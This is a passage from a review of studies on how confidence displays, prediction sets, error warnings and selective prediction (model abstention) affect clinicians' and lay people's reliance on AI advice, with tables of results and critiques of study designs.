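Physicians in the treatment group always saw both cues, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark accuracy was the same on every vignette, so it could not help physicians tell good advice from bad. Any benchmark figure above 50% would also have overstated how often the advice was right in the trial. Showing the figure could still have helped by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The case-specific rating seems more likely to have produced most of the effect, but showing that would require two more groups, each shown only one cue, as in Bondi and colleagues' four conditions.

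Both cues appeared only when a physician opened the panel containing the advice. If some physicians ignored the panel, the effect on those who used it was probably larger than 7.6 points.

The planted errors may have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Other models have a good chance of detecting a mistake that researchers insert into a model's advice, and GPT-5.1 was rating an altered version of its own work. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may give it a high confidence rating, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The light could then be orange or even green beside a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might trust that diagnosis more than they would have without the light.

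False alarms would also make up a larger share of red lights in practice than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red on 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. When half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, 1,000 patients produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false ones. Physicians may stop paying attention to red lights if they find that about seven in ten are false.

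### Learning to correct a misleading signal

People might learn from experience how far to trust a confidence display. Li and Steyvers tested this in *Learning to Trust* (2026) with 200 members of the public recruited through Prolific. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had more dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was.

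The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every condition. An overconfident AI was more likely to be right than wrong only when its confidence exceeded about 75%. For an underconfident AI, the threshold was about 25%. A reversed AI was right more often when it reported low confidence.

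| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten trials. They evidently learned that when this AI displayed 70% confidence, its answer was probably wrong.

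Li and Steyvers model this learning with a formula that links the AI's stated confidence, c, to the accuracy that a participant believes it has, v:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. With a lower b, the person trusts the AI less at every confidence level. With a negative w, the person trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

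After each trial, the participant compares v with what happened. If they thought the AI was 89% likely to be right and it was wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. The model multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to b. It adjusts w in a similar way, with larger changes when the stated confidence is far from 50%. In the overconfident condition, the estimated value of b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so participants treated 50% confidence as about 65% at the start and about 13% by the end.

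The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. By the end, these participants mostly ignored the confidence figure. They had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the prediction was right, but had not learned that it made an error more likely.

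Clinicians would rarely have such good conditions for learning. Participants found out at once whether the AI was right, and it was wrong about 25 times in 50 trials. A clinician whose model is wrong on 5% of cases would need 500 cases to see as many errors, and would have to find out the correct answer for each. The AI's confidence figures were also unusually informative. Someone who knew what they meant could have judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time. Because participants had no useful judgment of their own about the dots, the experiment does not show whether they could weigh the AI's confidence against their own.

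Physicians learned less well in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), where an AI wrongly classified patients into two groups. In one experiment a treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in another it worked for neither. Physicians trusted the AI's classification in both experiments rather than using the available information to override it, and in the second they did not realise that the treatment was completely ineffective. Different feedback may partly explain why these results differ from Li and Steyvers', because it is harder to notice that a treatment works equally well in two groups than to read that the AI's last answer was wrong.

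### How a prediction set works

A low confidence figure gives people a reason to doubt an answer but no alternative to it. A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The list is usually short when the model's confidence is high and longer when it is low.

The usual method, conformal prediction, can use any model that gives each possible answer a score. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to the possible causes of a patient's breathing failure, and a hospital wants its sets to contain the true cause 80% of the time:

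1. The hospital takes nine past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model did not see in training. It records the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis: 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
2. It adds one to the number of patients and multiplies by the chosen rate, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest probability, 30%, becomes the cut-off.
3. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 30%.

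If the model gives a new patient 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for COPD, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives another patient 48%, 36% and 16%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure, so it leaves out the correct diagnosis if that patient has COPD.

The method works because, when the new patient and the nine past ones are ranked by the probability the model gave their true diagnosis, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of those places, that probability meets the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis 80% of the time. This holds only if new patients resemble the past ones. The 80% is an average across patients, so the sets could contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and far fewer of those with rare ones.

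Even when a prediction set contains the correct answer, people must still decide how to use it, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best way to do so as "underdefined". A physician who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" does not learn which is more likely, or how much weight to give a third diagnosis they had in mind. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts, and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones.

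### Do sets reduce errors?

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) compared prediction sets with single answers in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. They recruited 30 people through Prolific to classify 18 small photographs. Half saw the model's top answer, and half saw a set of answers built to contain the truth 90% of the time.

Participants shown a set of possible answers and those shown a single answer were both right 76% of the time, but those shown sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the others. The researchers had chosen six of the images because the model's top answer was wrong but the set contained the right one, which should have favoured the sets. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy, but the sets clearly raised trust more than accuracy. Babbar and colleagues call the participants experts,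 but they were members of the public.

A second experiment, with 60 participants, included three images whose prediction sets omitted the correct label. One group saw those sets, while the other saw no sets for those images because the system deferred. On the remaining 12 images, both groups saw sets that contained the correct label, but the second group's were shorter.

Babbar and colleagues report accuracy for all 15 images and for 12 of them, so readers can work out accuracy on the other three by subtraction.

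| Images | Standard sets | Shorter sets, with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 67% | 76% |
| 12 where the set contained the truth | 81% | 88% |
| 3 where the standard set missed it | about 11% | about 28% |

The misleading sets therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 17 points, to less than half of what participants achieved without them. Rounding alone could change this estimate by nine points, and three hand-picked images are a weak basis for a general figure. If the system told participants that it had deferred, the notice could also have helped them. But the result suggests that H for a prediction set can be large when the set omits the correct answer.

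In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial with three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, judging the emotion in online comments, and identifying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They randomly assigned people on Prolific to work with no help, with a fixed list of the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set of varying length.

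| Task | Top answer right | Set contained the right answer | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate in all three tasks than people given the fixed lists. The fixed lists contained the right answer at least as often, so the advantage must have come from the sets' varying length. The sets were shorter on easy cases, which narrowed the choice, and longer on hard ones, which indicated uncertainty.

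But the trial had no group that saw a single answer, so it does not show whether sets are better than the usual display. Its averages also combine cases where the set contained the correct answer with the few where it did not. On the emotions task, a single answer would have been wrong in 33% of cases, while the set missed the correct answer in 8%. Sets could therefore reduce total errors considerably even if each set that missed the correct answer did more harm than a wrong single answer.

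If people may choose only from the model's set of answers, they will always be wrong when it omits the correct one, even if they know it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes studies by Straitouri and colleagues in which this restriction improved accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues note that the first of those studies used simulated experts, though a later one tested people. Suppose that in 100 cases a person alone gets 65 right among the 90 where the set contains the correct answer, and five among the ten where it does not. If the restriction raises the 65 to 80, total accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but accuracy on the other ten cases falls from 50% to zero.

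Other recent work focuses on methods. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two kinds of reader, one who always picks the right answer if the prediction set contains it and one who picks at random from the set. Both are always wrong when the set omits the right answer, so the simulation assumes the greatest possible harm in those cases instead of measuring it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the person proposes a set first and the AI refines it, with a limit on how often the AI may make the set worse. This might protect a correct answer the person already had in mind, but whether it does in practice depends on how people choose their first set.

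### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning is much easier to provide than a case-by-case signal. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments with lay participants, who imagined they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease from samples of dark and light cells. The majority colour determined the correct answer.

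An AI made recommendations on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them. The ten all had the same mix of colours, for example 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. In the second, some of the 198 Prolific participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its subgroups.

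| Experiment and information given | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: Warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

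The first experiment only weakly supports the conclusion Vicente and Matute draw from it, that designers should emphasise an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The difference between the error-rate and accuracy wordings was not significant.

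The general warning reduced errors by about 12 points in the second experiment and only 3 in the third. Both estimates are imprecise, so these results conflict less than they appear to. Combining them using the published averages and standard deviations gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16. A warning may therefore help, but most of the harm remains. In the third experiment, H was 31 points without the warning and 28 with it, compared with people who never had the AI.

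The warning may have done more to stop people from copying the AI's bias once they worked alone. In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more errors at that stage than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked. But the difference between warned (15%) and unwarned (24%) participants was not significant, so this effect is also uncertain.

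Participants followed the AI even though they did not think it was infallible. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated the error rate at 20% and 19%, respectively, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately but made the most errors themselves. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment did not overrate their aid either.

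One reason may be that a general warning gives no information about the particular case. It can make people more cautious about every recommendation, right or wrong, whereas a deferral notice or a red light can make them more cautious about specific ones. These experiments could not show much of the harm from general caution, because the task was so easy that people seldom needed the AI. On harder tasks, people who distrust all advice could lose much of the benefit of correct advice.

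### Awareness and the EU AI Act

According to Vicente and Matute, Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's strengths and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They point out that current legislation does not specify what adequate supervision consists of or what skills it requires.

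These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and the second covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

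The evidence suggests that awareness alone will not be enough. Warned participants in the third experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, could see the sample themselves and could reject any recommendation. Where the AI was wrong, they still made far more errors than people who worked without it. They were lay people with nothing at stake in a made-up diagnosis, so professionals might do better. But the article concerns what overseers are able to do, and a system could meet all of these conditions while its overseers still accepted many of its errors. A hospital or agency would have to measure overseers' decisions on cases where the system is wrong to find out whether this happens.

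## Withholding wrong predictions: what clinicians do when the model abstains

Warnings and confidence displays leave a wrong prediction on the screen and rely on people to reject it. After the 2023 experiment with biased models and heatmaps, the researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, AuntMinnie reports. Selective prediction withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong, so clinicians cannot follow them. The results then depend on how clinicians decide the cases on which the model abstains.

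### The assumption behind the simulations

Researchers often estimate the benefit of selective prediction without trying the finished system on anyone. They collect people's answers with and without the model and work out what would have happened if it had abstained on some cases. Let w be the share of cases on which it abstains, S people's accuracy with predictions on the remaining cases, and U their unaided accuracy on the cases where it abstains. The projected accuracy is

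(1 − w)S + wU.

U comes from people who had no model, as it did for the Serengeti rule, so the formula assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has abstained. Bondi and colleagues noted that most earlier work made this assumption. The formula also assumes that S stays the same, although people might trust the displayed predictions more if they know the system hides doubtful ones.

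In an experiment published in 2023, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but its mistakes also turned 132 right answers into wrong ones. The researchers estimated that such harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones when the model's output was between about 0.10 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output was in that range for 16 of the scans.

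They then simulated a third round in which the AI abstained on those 16 scans, using each clinician's unaided answers for the 16 and their AI-assisted answers for the other 184. Harmful switches fell from 132 to 77, and total mistakes across 8,000 readings fell from 290 to 265.

No clinician read the 16 scans knowing that the AI had abstained. The entire reduction of 25 mistakes comes from 640 readings (16 scans by 40 clinicians), a gain of 3.9 percentage points in accuracy on those scans. If the deferral notice lowered clinicians' accuracy by four points, the benefit would disappear. The researchers also used the same readings to choose which outputs to withhold and to estimate the benefit, which tends to make the benefit look larger than it would be on new scans.

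### An experiment with three predictions per patient

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. This is the later experiment on acute respiratory failure mentioned in the discussion of heatmaps.

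Each clinician read nine vignettes, drawn from a set of 45 based on real patients. They rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each contributing to the patient's breathing failure. They then chose whether to give the standard treatments, which are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

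The first three vignettes had no AI input. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to use a system that withheld some of them. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. A clinician in this group might see a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD and a deferral notice for pneumonia. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral notice did not indicate whether the patient had the condition and that they should judge this for themselves.

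The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish those diagnoses. Of the model's 135 predictions (three for each of the 45 patients), the researchers picked 28 to withhold, of which 10% were correct. Both groups saw the other 107, of which 91% were correct. These percentages imply that the system withheld about 25 wrong predictions and three right ones, and displayed about ten wrong ones.

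The main results cover only the 28 questions on which the model could abstain. Clinicians also answered these questions in the vignettes without AI, which provide a baseline for how they do without a prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment** | | | |
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives: needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
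| False positives: given but not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Diagnosis** | | | |
| Accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False negatives: condition missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False positives: condition wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

These estimates come from separate statistical models that adjust for differences between clinicians and between patients, so the rows are not exactly consistent with each other. For instance, false-negative and false-positive rates of 42% and 41% would give a treatment accuracy of about 58%, but the estimate is 55%. Elsewhere in the paper, Jabbour and colleagues report diagnostic accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, which follow nearly the same pattern.

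### Fewer unneeded treatments, but more missed ones

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points and diagnostic accuracy by 10. These figures slightly understate H because three of the 28 predictions were right. Clinicians who saw the predictions made more false negatives and more false positives, as one would expect, because a wrong prediction gives a low score to a patient who has the condition and a high score to one who does not.

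Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the unneeded treatment that showing them had added, but none of the added missed treatment. Suppose the model abstains on 200 patients, 100 with a condition and 100 without it. Without AI, clinicians would leave 31 of the patients with the condition untreated and treat 40 of those without it. With the deferral notice, they would leave 42 untreated and treat 41 unnecessarily. Eleven more patients would therefore go without antibiotics, diuretics or steroids they needed, an increase of 35%. Delaying these treatments could be serious in acute respiratory failure.

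Clinicians therefore decided differently than they would have without a model. When they saw a deferral notice, they missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw a prediction that was usually wrong.

Even so, withholding these predictions was better than showing them, because it left missed treatments almost unchanged and reduced unneeded ones by 14 points. Choosing between a system that sometimes abstains and no AI at all is harder, and also depends on the 107 predictions that both groups saw. Treatment accuracy on those questions was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with some withheld.

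The next table combines both sets of questions. It applies the published error rates to all 135 treatment decisions. It assumes that patients had 43 of the 135 possible conditions, 14 of them among the 28 on which the model could abstain. (The paper gives these proportions only indirectly, through the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.)

| Expected errors in 135 decisions | No AI | All predictions shown | Some predictions withheld |
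|---|---|---|---|
| Needed treatment not given | 8.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Unneeded treatment given | 23.5 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Total | 32.2 | 30.5 | 27.3 |

By this calculation, selective prediction prevents about five errors compared with no AI. The whole reduction comes from fewer unneeded treatments. Missed treatments rise very slightly, because clinicians missed more of the conditions on which the model abstained but fewer of those on which it made a prediction. The latter drop, from 15% to 11%, was not statistically significant, so the overall balance is uncertain. But a hospital that counted only total missed treatments could overlook the greater risk to patients for whom the model abstained.

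For diagnosis, false negatives rose by seven points compared with no AI and false positives fell by seven, while accuracy barely changed. Clinicians seem to have required more evidence before diagnosing a condition when the model had abstained. A hospital might accept or even welcome this change, depending on the condition. Requiring more evidence cannot explain the treatment results, because missed treatments rose by 11 points without any fall in unneeded ones.

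### Why clinicians might have missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the model's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it. All of them had confirmed beforehand that an abstention notice did not mean this, but someone can choose the right definition on a form and still be influenced by a missing score beside two others. This explanation fits the diagnoses, where clinicians made fewer false positives as well as more false negatives, but it fits the treatments less well.

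If clinicians did take an abstention as reassurance, they were wrong. Based on the proportions used for the table above, about half of the conditions on which the model abstained were present, compared with only 27% of the others. A notice that the model had abstained should therefore have made clinicians more inclined to suspect the condition, although they had no way to know this.

The other main explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The displayed conditions may have come to mind more easily. If the system gives a high score for heart failure and abstains on pneumonia, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not think hard about a second cause.

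The published results do not show which explanation is correct, but researchers could test them. If availability bias is responsible, clinicians should miss more when another condition has a high score than when both other scores are low, and they should do no worse than without AI when the model abstains on all three conditions. If clinicians take abstention as reassurance, they should miss more than without AI in all of these situations.

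Clinicians also rated how difficult each vignette was, from 1 ("not at all difficult") to 4. Ratings averaged 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld. Jabbour and colleagues had expected clinicians to conclude from a withheld prediction that the model had struggled with the case. They raise the possibility that clinicians then reasoned more slowly and analytically, and cite research linking such reasoning to more diagnostic errors. This is nearly the opposite of Bondi and colleagues' suggestion that a deferral notice helps because people concentrate harder. The evidence here is slight, because the ratings differ by only a tenth of a point and the median time for the whole survey was 20 minutes in the group with withheld predictions and 19 in the other.

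### Training and earlier experience

Jabbour and colleagues also compared clinicians by training and by whether they had used similar tools before. These comparisons were exploratory. The groups were too small for significance tests, and most of the confidence intervals are at least 25 points wide. The table gives results for treatment on the 28 questions.

| | Accuracy: no AI | All shown | Withheld | False negatives: no AI | All shown | Withheld |
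|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| Physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Had used such tools | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not used them | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Wrong predictions seem to have harmed nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, more than physicians. Their treatment accuracy fell by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. The two groups were almost equally accurate without AI, so starting accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who usually work under a physician's supervision, may have less confidence in their own judgment or be more used to agreeing with someone else's diagnosis.

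These clinicians also gained more when the system withheld the predictions, recovering 13 of the 18 points, while physicians recovered only 2 of their 10. But both groups missed more treatments than they had without AI, so longer training does not seem to have prevented that problem.

Clinicians who had used clinical decision support tools before returned to their unaided accuracy when the model abstained, and their false negatives rose by only two percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. Familiarity with the tools may help people treat an abstention notice as neutral. However, the advantage was much smaller for diagnosis, where false negatives rose by five points among experienced clinicians and eight among the rest. The experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians. Jabbour and colleagues call this group "AI-experienced", but many of the support tools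 the survey asked about do not use AI.

They suggest that formal training could reduce the problem by teaching clinicians to keep considering a condition when the model abstains, but they did not test this.

### How firm the result is

A real system would not have the right answers, so it would have to use something like the model's confidence to determine when to abstain. It would withhold more right predictions and display more wrong ones than this system did. The experiment therefore probably shows selective prediction near its best, although the system still displayed about ten wrong predictions.

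The comparison with the baseline is less secure because the vignettes without AI always came first. False negatives for treatment rose by 10 points in one AI group and 11 in the other, but clinicians becoming less thorough as the survey went on could also explain a rise like this. They did not miss more treatments on the 107 other questions in the later vignettes, which is evidence against a general decline. However, the predictions on those questions were mostly correct and may have masked one. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether false negatives also rose without it.

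The researchers chose diagnosis in advance as the main outcome, and its rise in false negatives was not statistically significant. The rise in missed treatments was significant, but treatment was not the main test, although it matters more directly to patients. False negatives rose for both outcomes, so the finding is plausible, but the 35% increase in missed treatments needs confirmation before anyone relies on its size.

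Treatment is also harder to score than diagnosis. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 28% of the conditions that patients did not have but treated 40% of them. They evidently treated some conditions as a precaution, even though they thought them less likely than not. The study counts these treatments as errors, but some may have been sensible given the information available.

Withholding predictions may not have fully restored clinicians' accuracy. With the notice, neither diagnostic nor treatment accuracy differed significantly from the baseline, but treatment accuracy was seven points lower. The study had enough clinicians to detect a ten-point fall in diagnostic accuracy, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Showing that the two conditions were equivalent would have required ruling out any difference large enough to matter.

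The significance tests compare each AI group with the baseline, not with the other AI group, so they don't directly test the gain from withholding predictions, which was nine points for diagnosis and five for treatment. The participants were also answering an online survey, and Jabbour and colleagues note that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients.

### Why the wildlife photographs gave a different result

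In the camera-trap experiment, participants did better with a deferral notice than without one. They answered one question about each photograph, so when the system gave the notice without a prediction, they had only the photograph to go on. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study answered three questions about each patient, and the system usually withheld one prediction and displayed the other two. Because clinicians could still see two predictions, the missing one could look informative.

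This difference is a plausible cause, and availability bias in particular depends on it, but the experiments differ in other ways. Bondi and colleagues' participants were lay people who did little better than guessing when they saw neither message, so many could probably have improved by looking harder. The clinicians started with more knowledge and a clearer task, and may have had less to gain from extra effort. Easier images could also account for some of the notice's apparent benefit with the photographs.

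If the problem comes from withholding only some of a patient's predictions, a designer could have the system withhold all three whenever one is doubtful. For Jabbour and colleagues' patients, this would withhold 41 more predictions, most of them right. If each of those raised treatment accuracy by five to seven points, as the 107 predictions shown did on average, clinicians would lose two or three right decisions. They would regain about two if their accuracy on the 28 doubtful questions returned to its unaided level. Withholding all three predictions would therefore leave treatment accuracy roughly unchanged and lower diagnostic accuracy, since there are hardly any lost diagnostic decisions to regain. It might still be worthwhile where missed treatment is especially dangerous. This calculation assumes that clinicians who see no predictions for a patient decide as they would unaided, which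 the experiment did not test.

### When the system withholds the wrong predictions imperfectly

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested three auditors, programs that estimate which of a model's predictions are likely to be wrong or highly uncertain and withhold them. The study used records of emergency patients from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. One model predicted at arrival whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

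Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated their responses to the model, so no clinicians took part in the experiment. The simulation used two rules based on earlier research. The simulated clinicians always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time otherwise. They changed their decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. If the auditor withheld the prediction, they kept their original decision.

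The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome ranks as higher risk than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | With an auditor (range of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
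| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Arrival, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |

At discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, withholding predictions prevented most or all of the harm caused by showing every prediction. In Boston, though, clinicians still did worse with each of the three auditors than with no model. On arrival, where the model was better, the auditors removed much of its benefit. Jabbour and colleagues largely avoided this loss from imperfect abstention by using the known answers to decide which predictions to withhold.

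An auditor can also seem safe only because it withholds too many predictions. For discharge in Nashville, one auditor's results matched those of clinicians alone on all three reported measures. It had apparently withheld almost every prediction that would have changed a decision, in which case the hospital would gain nothing from the model.

The simulation shares an assumption with the earlier ones, so it could not have shown an increase in false negatives like the one in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how people interpret a missing alert. Clinicians might ignore predictions that appear only some of the time, or they might learn that the system hides doubtful predictions and become less critical of the ones they see. If the model then got worse as the hospital's patients changed, and nobody updated the auditor, more wrong predictions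 would reach clinicians who had stopped checking them.

In the experiment with real clinicians, knowing that the system withheld some predictions made little difference to how much clinicians benefited from the rest. On the 107 questions where both groups saw the model's prediction, diagnostic accuracy was 86% in both, and treatment accuracy was 83% with selective prediction and 81% without it. This is a little reassuring, but the clinicians saw only six patients with AI, too few to learn how reliable the displayed predictions were, and the results do not show how they responded to the few that were wrong.

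Brown and colleagues also tested whether withholding predictions would make decisions less fair across races, ages or sexes. With the realistic models, withholding was usually fairer than showing every prediction. A hospital would still need to check how often its own system abstained for each group. If it abstained more often for older patients, for example, and clinicians responded as they did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, older patients would account for more of the missed treatments.

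Brown and colleagues propose a clinical trial with three groups: one in which clinicians see every prediction, one in which the system withholds some, and one with no AI. The group without AI would provide a baseline throughout the trial, not only at the start. The trial would need to report missed and unneeded treatments separately, because a rise in one could cancel out a fall in the other.
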